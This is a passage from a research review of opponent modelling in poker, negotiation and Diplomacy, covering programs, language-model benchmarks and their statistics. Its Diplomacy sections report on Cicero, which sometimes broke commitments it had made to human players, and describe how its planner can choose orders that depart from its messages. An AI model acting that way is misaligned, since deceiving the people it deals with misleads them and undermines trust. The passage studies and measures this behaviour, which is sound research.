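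The researchers then tested the network with and without the record of earlier hands, in Leduc hold'em and in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. The opponents included programs from its training and new ones. The table gives winnings in big blinds per hand.

| Game | Opponents | With past hands | Past hands hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc | From training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc | New | 1.16 | 0.52 |
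| Kuhn | From training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn | New | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc hold'em, about half of the network's winnings depended on knowing the opponent's past play. Murgoci and colleagues call this a lower bound, because even without this record the network beat these weak players by more than an equilibrium strategy would. That is debatable, since a network that has always had this information can play worse when it is hidden than a network trained without it. The largest gains came against reckless opponents. Very cautious opponents lose so little to anyone that modelling them accurately is worth almost nothing.

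The network also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player, but this doesn't show that it is hard to exploit. Someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even against an equilibrium player, but loses every round to an opponent who notices. All the weak opponents in the tests had fixed strategies, except for a Kuhn poker program that switched between two styles every 50 hands. An opponent who pretended to be weak and then changed strategy would be a harder test.

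AlphaExploitem chooses its actions directly from the record of past hands, without explicitly predicting what the opponent will do. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) recommend this approach in *L2E*, arguing that explicit models of an opponent need a lot of data and add errors of their own. Their program practises against varied opponents until it can exploit a new one after a few games and a small adjustment to its network. A program like this can adapt well to opponents without producing any predictions to score.

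### What language models gain from knowing the opponent

Researchers can ask language models to forecast an opponent's play or give them a perfect forecast. Shadarevian and colleagues gave models the opponent's strategy in the rulebook for GENSTRAT's betting games. Knowing the strategy improved results by 0.72 chips a game and brought the leading models close to the best possible reply. Of the three models tested with and without this information, only GPT-5.4 showed a statistically significant improvement in chips on its own.

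The models' play was already sound without this knowledge. In 27 solved games, the five leading models broke even against an equilibrium player, and the three weakest lost 0.88 chips a deal. GPT-6 Astra, one of the newest models in the study, chose an action that lost nothing against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions. As with AlphaExploitem, breaking even against an equilibrium player doesn't rule out exploitable habits. The strongest models almost always chose the same action in situations where an equilibrium player would randomise. Shadarevian and colleagues estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips a deal from these habits, but they assumed that the models played the equilibrium everywhere except at the decision in question, so the true figure may be higher.

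Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning that models wrote for 9,778 moves. In the games where hidden cards mattered most, each extra point for reasoning about those cards was associated with 1.15 more chips. Planning ahead had a similar association in games that rewarded it, but reasoning about the opponent was not associated with winning more.

This result is weak evidence about whether opponent modelling is useful, because each match was a single deal. The models had no memory of earlier deals and did not know whom they were playing, so they could reason about what opponents generally do but had almost no evidence about their current one. The study found substantial value in knowing an opponent's strategy, but it did not test whether the models could work out that strategy over repeated play.

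In *Readable Minds (2026)*, language models played poker with a memory for notes about their opponents. After a model first labelled an opponent's style, its play changed about twice as much as that of models without memory did at arbitrary points in the game. But only 55.4% of the 56 labels correctly described how the opponent departed from normal play. With so few labels, the true figure could be anywhere from about 42% to 68%, so this result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The models did tend to use stronger descriptions for opponents who played more unusually. Even so, a model that departs from sound play because of such unreliable labels could easily lose money.

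*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that models sometimes reason correctly but then act against that reasoning, as they do in matrix games. It addresses this by letting the model consult a program that calculates equilibrium play, so the model doesn't need to predict the opponent.

### Long matches with the cards shown

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) designed a poker contest that gives models a chance to learn about each other. Ten language models played two-player no-limit hold'em in matches of 100 hands. Each model was shown the full match history and, after every hand, both players' cards, even when someone had folded. This removes the problem of hidden cards that Southey and colleagues had to work around.

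The organisers also reduced the role of luck by having each pair of models play 20,000 hands and by running every sequence of 100 deals twice, with the players swapping seats and cards the second time. They instructed models to play the equilibrium strategy by default and depart from it only to exploit the opponent's tendencies. The table shows each model's winnings, how often it folded its big blind when the opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, and how often it reraised.

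| Model | Big blinds won per 100 hands | Folded to a raise | Raised again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 7.6% | 35.4% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 21.9% | 34.3% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 12.5% | 56.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 14.4% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 34.2% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 24.2% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 43.8% | 6.0% |
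| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 23.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 20.8% | 18.3% |

GPT-5.2's win rate was about three times the rate Libratus achieved against professionals, but only because GPT-5.2 played much weaker opponents. The poker ranking also differs from the chess ranking in the same study, where Gemini 3 Pro came first.

An observant opponent could exploit Gemini 3 Pro's habits. It folded 44% of the time when the opponent raised and almost never re-raised, so raising with weak hands against it carried little risk. Grok 4 won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents, so its high average came from large wins over a few of them. A player who exploits weak opponents might be expected to produce these results, but a fixed, very aggressive style could produce them without any adaptation.

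The published winnings can't distinguish between these explanations, because they are totals over all hands. If models were learning about their opponents, they should win more in the last 20 hands of a match than in the first 20, at least against opponents who were not learning as fast. Giving some models no history, as Murgoci and colleagues did with their network, would be a cleaner test.

The same contest could also directly test how well models predict their opponents. Before each call or fold, researchers could ask the model for the probability that its opponent was bluffing, in a separate query that doesn't affect its play. Since both hands become visible afterwards, researchers could score every forecast. They could then compare the scores with the winnings from those decisions to see how much of the difference in winnings between models comes from reading the opponent.

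## Negotiation: predicting a partner's priorities and offers

In two-player poker, one side wins what the other loses, but negotiators often care about different things. A negotiator who works out what the other side values can propose a deal that is better for both, so the main thing to predict is the other side's preferences. Unlike a poker hand, these stay the same throughout the negotiation.

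### Several issues and two private tables

Researchers usually study negotiations that settle several issues at once, such as a contract between a supplier and a shop. Each side has a private table of the points it gets for each outcome, and a walk-away value, the lowest total it will accept. The two sides take turns making offers that cover every issue until one accepts or a deadline passes.

| Issue | Options | Supplier's points | Shop's points |
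|---|---|---|---|
| Price | high / middle / low | 60 / 30 / 0 | 0 / 15 / 30 |
| Delivery | 3 weeks / 2 weeks / 1 week | 10 / 5 / 0 | 0 / 30 / 60 |
| Warranty | 1 year / 2 years / 3 years | 30 / 15 / 0 | 0 / 5 / 10 |

Meeting halfway on every issue gives each side 50 points. If the shop accepts a high price and a one-year warranty in return for delivery within a week, the supplier gets 90 points and the shop gets 60. This deal is on the Pareto frontier, the set of deals where neither side can gain without the other losing. Each side sees only its own points, so finding the frontier requires some idea of the other side's points.

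A negotiator can try to predict the partner's next move, meaning its next offer or whether it will accept the current one. The partner's actual move then shows whether the prediction was right. A negotiator can also try to infer the priorities behind the moves, which researchers score against the point tables they assigned. Doing one well doesn't guarantee doing the other well. A partner who repeats the same offer is easy to predict even if its priorities are unknown, and knowing the partner's whole point table doesn't reveal how quickly it will concede.

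### Inferring priorities from offers

Suppose the deadline is ten rounds and the supplier makes these four offers:

| Round | Price | Delivery | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 3 weeks | 1 year |
| 2 | high | 2 weeks | 1 year |
| 3 | high | 1 week | 2 years |
| 4 | high | 1 week | 3 years |

Frequency models assume that people hold firm on what matters to them. *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling* (Kuru, Doğru and colleagues, 2025) describes the classic version, in which an issue's score rises by 1 − t whenever it stays the same from one offer to the next, where t is the share of the negotiation time that has passed. Suppose price stays the same three times, at t = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so it scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1. Warranty stays the same once, at t = 0.2, and scores 0.8, while delivery stays the same once, at t = 0.4, and scores 0.6.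 Dividing each score by the total gives estimated weights of 60% for price, 23% for warranty and 17% for delivery, close to the true weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

The model also treats the options the supplier offers more often as the ones it likes more. One-week delivery appears twice and the other delivery times once each, so the model ranks one-week delivery as the supplier's favorite. In fact, the supplier likes it least and offered it as a concession. Frequency models are still in use, for example in *ChargingBoul* (2025), an agent that uses one to judge when to concede and also tries to estimate the opponent's bidding strategy.

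Bayesian models work as they do in poker, with possible point tables in place of possible strategies. They need an assumption about how the opponent concedes:

probability of an offer, given a table ∝ exp(−(points the offer gives the opponent − assumed target)² ÷ 2σ²)

Here σ sets how far offers usually stray from the target. Suppose the shop knows which options the supplier prefers on each issue and that the supplier's weights are 60, 30 and 10, but not which of the six possible orders the weights go in. If the shop assumes that the supplier's target starts at 100 points and falls by 10 with each offer, and σ is 10, the true order (price, warranty, delivery) gets a probability of 73%. The order price, delivery, warranty gets almost all the rest. But if the shop assumes that the target falls by 20 points with each offer, the true order gets only 4%, and an order with warranty first gets 59%.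 The offers are the same in both cases, so a wrong assumption about the supplier's strategy can lead the shop to the wrong conclusion about its priorities.

A partner's statements can also be evidence of its priorities. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Konishi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each message into a simple signal, such as a preference for one issue. The method assumes that the more weight a party gives an issue, the more likely it is to say that the issue matters. The probability of the supplier's true priority order rises from 73% to 89% if it says that warranty matters, but drops to 48% if it falsely says that delivery matters. Because the method assumes that such statements are broadly truthful, a partner has an incentive to lie. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*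 (2026) also uses a language model to interpret dialogue, and updates the probabilities of six possible priority orders every turn.

### Does a more accurate model get better deals?

The top three agents in the 2010 and 2011 editions of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition did not model their opponents, and they beat agents that did. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Online Opponent Models in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, give two possible reasons. A poor model can keep suggesting offers that the opponent dislikes, and when a negotiation has a real-time deadline, modelling leaves an agent less time to explore possible deals.

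To separate these effects, Baarslag and colleagues combined opponent models from competition agents with the same simple negotiating strategies. They ran 17,920 matches, some with a three-minute deadline and others with a fixed number of rounds and no time limit. For comparison, they included an agent with no opponent model and one with a perfect model of the opponent's preferences. The gap between those two is the most that any preference model could add to a given strategy.

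*Predicting the Performance of Opponent Models in Automated Negotiation* (2013), by the same four researchers, relates measures of accuracy to gains in performance. Research on predictive reliability in security games addresses a similar question.

In the 2012 experiments, an agent gathered the deals that were about equally good for itself and offered the one its opponent model rated best for the other side. A measure of the model's accuracy should therefore reflect how well it ranks deals. Kuru and colleagues score models by rank correlation, citing the 2013 study.

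The example shows why extra accuracy can stop paying. If the shop wants exactly 60 points, it has two options:

- a high price, one-week delivery and a one-year warranty, which gives the supplier 90 points
- a low price, two-week delivery and a one-year warranty, which gives the supplier 35 points

The frequency model rates the two deals at 100 and 31. It is wrong about delivery, but it leads to the same choice as a perfect model would. More accuracy would help only if it changed which deal ranks first, which is more likely when there are many similar deals.

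### Language models and the classical methods

Kuru and colleagues compared how well eight language models and two frequency models estimated both sides' preferences in a negotiation from their offers. The negotiators were four programs that concede in human-like ways, and they played 60 negotiations of up to 20 rounds in five settings. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true order of all possible deals, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The language model column averages the published scores of all eight models.

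| Setting | Language models (average) | Classic frequency model | Newer frequency model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Fruit | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Energy | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Holiday | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Island | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Kuru and colleagues conclude that language models outperform the classical methods in most settings. That holds if one picks the best of eight language models in each setting, but a negotiator would have to choose one beforehand. Averaged over the five settings, the classic frequency model scores 0.78, and the best single language model, o4-mini, scores 0.76.

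The prompt also told the language models that a partner's early offers reflect their true ideals and that the issues they change less often matter more to them. These are the assumptions behind the classical frequency model, so the comparison tests how well language models apply that method, not whether they would come up with it.

The language models did better at estimating how many points a deal was worth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.24 for the classic frequency model. Precise values help a negotiator judge whether an offer is above the partner's walk-away value, while a good ranking is enough for choosing between offers that are worth the same to the negotiator. The language models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

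### Projection

A negotiator can also guess a partner's priorities by assuming that they resemble its own. In *Mind or Message*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models for this kind of projection. Models from two families played 160 negotiations over five issues, each with five options. One issue was compatible, meaning both sides wanted the same outcome. The researchers then kept the transcripts fixed and asked a model to state a negotiator's beliefs about its partner, changing one detail at a time.

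The model correctly predicted the partner's top priority in 51.2% of cases, compared with 20% for random guessing. Its estimate of the partner's walk-away value was off by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Its confidence hardly helped to identify mistakes, averaging 0.54 when it predicted the top priority correctly and 0.52 when it did not.

In the projection test, an outside reader read the same transcript twice, each time with a different point table of its own. When its table matched the partner's, it named the partner's top priority 66.6% of the time. With the table reversed, accuracy fell to 51.6%. Only the table had changed, so the 15-point difference came from the reader's own preferences. Rewriting the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by 5.3 points, and describing the partner as senior or junior didn't change it.

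An outside reader in the baseline version scored 53.8%, so most of the difference came from higher scores when reader and partner wanted the same things. A test in which the two sides have similar preferences will therefore overstate how well someone reads a partner. Li and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for similar and opposed preferences. In their own negotiations, the two sides always had different top priorities, so a reader who simply assumed the partner shared their top priority would have scored zero on that question.

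They also found that a reader in the negotiator's position did no better than an outsider (51.2% against 53.8%), and concluded that taking part brings no advantage. But one model answered all 2,880 questions, while two families of models had done the negotiating, so in at least half of the cases the supposed participant was a different model reading the transcript. The comparison shows only that telling a reader it was the negotiator doesn't help.

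The model predicted what the partner believed about it 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the agents follow the conversation better than the preferences behind it. But the same model produced both the belief and the prediction, so the two were likely to match.

The negotiators reached agreement in 96.2% of cases, but only 0.7% of the deals were on the Pareto frontier, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. On the compatible issue, they missed the best outcome in 76.6% of deals, about the same rate as in random deals acceptable to both sides. They reached the best outcome on this issue in 26.7% of deals in the half with more accurate beliefs, compared with 18.8% in the other half. With about 77 deals in each half, the difference could easily be due to chance.

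These findings need replication. The negotiations were artificial, only two model families took part, and a single model supplied all the stated beliefs. The research comes from DailyAdvance, an organisation outside the established AI laboratories. The projection result is the most convincing because it rests on a simple comparison and appeared for both families in both roles, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points.

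### Predicting the next offer

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, directly tested how well a predictor could forecast a partner's next move. The partners were 91 agents that student teams had built for a competition, all based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or its lighter version. In one game, two agents divided a sum that shrank with delay, and in the other, a buyer and a seller negotiated a price. The predictor saw up to 16 of an agent's earlier games and forecast whether it would accept an offer and what offers it would make.

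The researchers compared three methods. The first asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a prediction. The second was a statistical model for data in tables, which used the game state and a numerical summary of the dialogue. The third added to these inputs the internal activity of a small language model that had read the game so far. The table shows results with 16 earlier games.

| Method | Accept or reject: division | Accept or reject: price | Next offer: division | Next offer: price |
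|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.3 | 0.51 |
| Statistical model | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| With a small language model's activity | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The accept-or-reject score is the chance that the predictor rates an offer the agent accepted as more acceptable than one it rejected, so guessing scores 0.5. The offer score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always naming the average offer. Gemini was useful for predicting acceptance, but it predicted how an agent would divide the money less accurately than always naming the average offer would. With no earlier games to go on, however, its accept-or-reject score in the price game was 0.49.

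Part of this gap exists because the statistical model also learned from up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other language models, which Gemini did not see. A statistical model is still the better choice for forecasting an unfamiliar partner's numbers if such data exist. The small language model's internal activity improved predictions more than its stated answer did, so the activity apparently contained information that the answer left out.

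A negotiator can use a forecast of acceptance to choose an offer. *ASTRA* (2025) describes a negotiating agent that scores each possible offer partly by the estimated probability that the partner will accept. The value of such forecasts depends on the stakes, as with bluffs in poker. If a rejected offer earns nothing, an offer worth 70 points with a 60% chance of acceptance earns 42 points on average, while a safer offer worth 50 points with a 90% chance earns 45.

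Predicting how a population plays may be enough when partners change from game to game. *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (Srivastava and Aqlan, 2026) describes a rule-based agent entered in a competition that scored each result as a percentile of what others had earned in the same position. When bargaining over a sum, the agent based its demands on the record of earlier payoffs, within limits set by equilibrium theory. In replays against recorded opponents, removing the adjustments for how people and programs played lowered its score by 3 to 4 percentile points per game. Playing only the equilibrium strategy lowered it by 5 to 8 points even in replays where the record determined every reply.

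The replayed opponents could not react to the new strategy, and for one change that the researchers had also tested live, the replay showed roughly twice the effect of the live test. The entry finished 26th of 71. Opponents' decisions to accept or reject offers were fairly regular. Of the 19,454 opponents who had done both, 93.1% behaved as if they had a single minimum share they would accept. In the model that the researchers fitted to these decisions, the minimum rose with an opponent's patience, but far less steeply than equilibrium theory predicts.

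### Using what one knows about a partner

Konishi and colleagues measured both accuracy and results in a simulated six-party negotiation over a sports facility. Only three of the 720 possible deals were acceptable to everyone. All parties were copies of GPT-4.1, and the researchers ran 500 negotiations with each method. The error column shows the error in the leading party's estimates of the others' points.

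| Method of estimating preferences | Squared error | Everyone agreed, only the leader estimates | Everyone agreed, all parties estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, offers and messages | 159 | 46% | 62% |
| Language model's direct estimate | 163 | 40% | 32% |
| Bayesian, offers only | 189 | 45% | 56% |
| None | – | 37% | 37% |

The direct estimates were almost as accurate as those of the best method, but when all parties used them, agreement was less common than with no estimates. The Bayesian method that used only offers had the largest error, yet parties using it reached agreement far more often. Konishi and colleagues suggest that their method did best because its errors were spread more evenly across the parties. Three methods are too few to establish how accuracy relates to agreement, but the results show that average error can be a poor guide to how often parties agree.

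In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave negotiators a ranked summary of the other side's preferences, which removed most of the need to infer them. Copies of the language model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, 100 times in each condition. Scores ran from 0 for the walk-away value to 1 for the ideal deal. When only the seller had the summary, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 22%. The seller's drop is small enough to be chance, but the seller clearly did not gain from the summary.

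In their written reasoning, informed models usually stated the other side's priorities correctly. Sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting enough in return. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than either side's preferences. Requiring both sides to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient, and it raised the share of negotiations between informed negotiators that ended without a deal from 13% to 20%.

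Training a model to act on its beliefs about a partner may help. *EpiAgent* (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B in two alternating stages. In one, the model guessed the partner's hidden negotiating style and was rewarded if the guess made the partner's actual next reply easier to predict. In the other, it learned to choose actions based on such guesses. Predicting the next move thus taught the model about hidden traits without showing it the right answers.

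The researchers then replaced the trained model's beliefs with random or true ones, leaving everything else unchanged. In one bargaining role, the average reward was 0.009 with random beliefs, 0.160 with the model's own and 0.197 with true ones. In the other role, the rewards were 0.406, 0.429 and 0.506. This is direct evidence that better beliefs can lead to better results, which comparing accurate and inaccurate negotiators cannot provide. However, the model's own beliefs gave only a small gain over random ones in the second role, and the only opponent was an untrained model prompted to reason before acting.

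Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, turned this kind of intervention into a general test. An agent negotiates a price with a simulated partner whose walk-away price, urgency and attitude are hidden from the agent but known to the researchers. They compare the agent's result in three conditions with that of a near-optimal program:

- The agent forms its own beliefs about the partner.
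- It receives the exact probabilities that the evidence supports.
- It receives the partner's true characteristics.

The improvement from the first condition to the second measures the loss from poor inference, and the improvement from the second to the third measures the loss from unavoidable uncertainty. Any remaining gap is a failure to use the information. In tests of 13 language models, the leading ones nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much they gained from the deal and in how accurate their beliefs about the partner were.

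## Diplomacy: predicting what human players intend

Accepted deals were binding in the negotiation experiments, but players of the board game Diplomacy can break any agreement, so they have to predict whether others will keep their promises. Seven players, each running a European power from 1901 onwards, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. If nobody does, the players usually share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% of the points each.

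On most turns, players talk privately in pairs, then write orders for their units in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so one unit can't push another out of a region unless a third unit supports the attack. That third unit may belong to another player, but its support counts only if its order names the exact move the attacker makes. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains that the game is designed so that no one can win without help. The rules involve no dice, so someone who knew all seven players' orders could work out the next position exactly, but the orders are hard to predict. A unit has 26 legal orders on average, and a player with many units often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations.

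### Why self-play fails among people

Much of the research uses no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk and can signal only through their orders. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained a program, DipNet, to imitate the players in more than 150,000 human games, much as Maia imitates chess players. The alternative is self-play without human data, which produced superhuman programs in chess and poker.

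Which equilibrium strategy a program finds matters in Diplomacy, but not in two-player zero-sum games, where every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same minimum expected result. Suppose England and France want to drive Germany out of Belgium, which takes one unit to move in and another to support it. If both move, both attacks fail, and if both support, nothing happens. Either country moving with the other's support is an equilibrium. A program that has only played copies of itself may have learned to move whenever it plays England. If it then plays with people who expect France to move, the attack fails, even though both sides are following sensible conventions.

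*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program trained entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players, after an adjustment for luck. The researchers then tested it in the seven-player game, with one program facing six copies of another. One of the other programs, SearchBot, looks one turn ahead using networks trained on human games.

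| Lone program | Against six DipNets | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – |
| Self-play starting from human data | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |

DORA scored less than an equal share against SearchBots, and SearchBot did far worse among DORAs. When two DORAs were trained from different random starting points, each scored only 3% to 8% against six copies of the other. DORA's weak results among human-like programs therefore probably come more from unfamiliar conventions than from poor tactics. The program in the last row began with networks trained on human games, and during training it chose among orders that the human-trained network proposed. It did much better than DORA against SearchBots, but it also failed among DORAs.

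### Planning close to human play

A program that copies people will at best play like them, and one that ignores their habits can't cooperate with them. Jacob and colleagues developed a compromise called piKL, which belongs to the same project as their human-like chess search. It begins with an imitation model, a network trained to predict human orders, and assumes that each player maximises

expected payoff − λ × distance from the imitation model

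The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the player's probabilities match the model's and grows as they move apart. If the other players' behaviour is fixed, the solution is

probability of an option ∝ probability in the imitation model × exp(expected payoff ÷ λ)

If the imitation model rated all options equally likely, this would be the quantal response model from security games, except that λ has the opposite effect. Here a larger λ keeps players closer to human habits and makes them pursue payoff less.

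Suppose a neighbour has promised support. The imitation model gives a 90% chance that the neighbour keeps the promise and a 10% chance that the neighbour attacks. Attacking would raise the neighbour's expected share of the points from 20% to 25%.

| λ | Predicted chance of an attack |
|---|---|
| Imitation model alone | 10% |
| 0.3 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 15% |
| 0.03 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 94% |

In a real game, each player's expected payoffs depend on what the others do, so the algorithm updates every player's probabilities over many rounds until the probabilities settle. In Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues' method predicted human orders at least as well as imitation alone and played much better.

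*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of planning during self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The program treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, because some people follow habit and others calculate. It models them as human-like, but its own λ is very small after the first turn, so it mostly pursues its own payoff.

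A tournament of 200 games tested two versions of Diplodocus against 62 people. The six people in each game knew that one of their opponents was a program, but not which one. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, with average scores of 27% and 26%. DORA ranked 32nd with 13%, close to an equal share among seven players. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus was better than the best humans.

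As DORA trained, it got worse at predicting people's orders in about 630 human games held out from the imitation model's training. One version of Diplodocus became much stronger while its prediction accuracy stayed high. Better prediction went with better results here, but staying close to human play could have caused both.

The program BRBot shows the limits of acting on an accurate forecast. It learned the best response to the imitation model and scored 23% in the tournament. In a larger test against a mixed group of programs, it scored 18%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. According to the researchers, BRBot learned to rely on blunders that the imitation model makes but people avoid.

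### Cicero as a prediction system

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, Meta's program for the full game, in which players talk to each other. The dataset contained 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy, of which 40,408 included conversations, with 12.9 million messages in total. Cicero combines a forecast of every player's orders, a planner and a language model that writes messages.

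In Cicero, a language model trained on human Diplomacy games predicts every player's orders from the position, past orders and the conversations Cicero has seen. The model is easy to mislead on its own. In one position, it gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, although England had never agreed to this, and the model gave an 85% chance that the army would go to Belgium. Players in the training games normally send such thanks after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the thanks as a sign of one.

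Cicero uses this model as the imitation model in piKL, so it also considers whether each player would gain from the predicted orders. It doesn't separately judge whether a message is a lie. If a neighbour promises peace but would profit from attacking, the planner raises its estimate of the chance of an attack, as in the example above. Cicero uses six values of λ between 0.001 and 0.3. With the neighbour's payoffs held fixed, averaging over these values gives a 60% chance of an attack, compared with the imitation model's 10%.

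Cicero runs this calculation separately with each of the other six players, because each player sees only their own conversations. If Cicero, playing Italy, secretly agrees on a move with Austria, it shouldn't predict that France will react to the plan. It then combines the six forecasts and adjusts them for the likelihood that other players have coordinated in conversations it can't see.

**Choosing its own orders.** Cicero picks the option with the highest value of

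expected payoff + 0.003 × ln(probability in the imitation model)

The second term only slightly favours orders that fit what Cicero has said. When the imitation model gives one option a 90% probability and another 10%, Cicero will still choose the less likely one if it raises Cicero's expected score by 0.7 percentage points.

**Writing messages from planned orders.** Cicero's planner decides what to propose and passes the language model an intent, which consists of the orders Cicero plans for itself and the orders it wants from the recipient. For the recipient, the planner picks the orders they might plausibly play that would help Cicero most. To train the language model, the researchers labelled millions of human messages with intents, using a second model that predicted orders from the conversation so far. They trained this second model without the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive.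 On 194 hand-labelled messages, its predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given only the conversation. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or revealed too much.

### What the dialogue was worth

Cicero played 40 games in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods, and the organisers didn't tell the other players that it was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five.

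In the same paper, the researchers compared the orders Cicero planned before each round of talks with those it gave afterwards, counting support moves between Cicero and another player where the supported unit made the move. There were 2.08 of these per game with the earlier orders and 2.60 with the final ones, an increase of a quarter. Human players had 3.51. A supporting player has to know exactly what the partner will do, so the increase suggests that the talks helped Cicero foresee other players' orders.

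The researchers also tested versions of Cicero with parts removed, running 280 simulated games for each pairing. In each game, one program played against six copies of either Cicero or an imitation agent, which drew both its orders and its messages from models of human play. The table gives the lone program's average score, with standard errors of at most 2 points.

| Lone program | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
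|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | – |
| Cicero, sending none and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, judging positions from human games only | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The cleanest test of whether reading messages helps compares the two versions of Cicero that sent none. The one that used other players' messages in its forecasts scored about 3 points higher against imitation agents, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

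Sending messages looks far more valuable, but mostly because the opponents were imitation agents with a flaw. They had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages usually treat each other well, so they were friendly to any program that wrote a lot. Removing the intents from Cicero's messages didn't lower its score. Against six Ciceros, extra messages made almost no difference.

The last row shows that predicting people isn't enough to beat them. The imitation agent uses the same kind of forecast as Cicero but plays the predicted orders itself. It scored 4.5% against six Ciceros, while a lone Cicero scored 32% against six imitation agents.

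### Comparing promises with orders

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested whether Cicero owed its wins to skilful talk. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and Cicero playing all the other powers. They told the players that a program was taking part, and measured deception and persuasion as follows:

1. Before the talks, each person entered the orders they planned to give. The researchers took Cicero's plans from its internal records.
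2. A trained parser translated messages into game actions, such as a German fleet moving to Sweden.
3. After the turn, the researchers compared plans, messages and final orders.

Germany breaks a commitment if it tells England that its fleet will go to Sweden but leaves the move out of its final orders. England persuades Germany if Germany hadn't planned the move but makes it after England suggests it.

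| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments per message | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People broke commitments and persuaded other people about twice as often as Cicero did. The persuasion figures are more reliable, since 81% of the cases of persuasion the method identified were correct, compared with 51% of the broken commitments. The method also misses deception that doesn't involve a specific move, such as a false offer of alliance. And it counts players as persuaded even if they changed plans independently, as long as someone had suggested the new move.

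Cicero's low success rate with people may also come from their distrust of programs. By the end of a game, players could fairly reliably identify which powers Cicero was running. Players in the original league didn't know a program was playing, so Cicero may have been more persuasive there.

The players also marked the lies they sent and the messages they suspected were lies. They suspected 162 of the 2,276 messages from other people, but only five of those were among the 45 that senders had marked as lies. Picking 162 messages at random would have caught about three. People in this study therefore had almost no ability to tell from a message whether its sender was lying, though this count might miss lies they noticed from later moves.

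### Tactics or talk?

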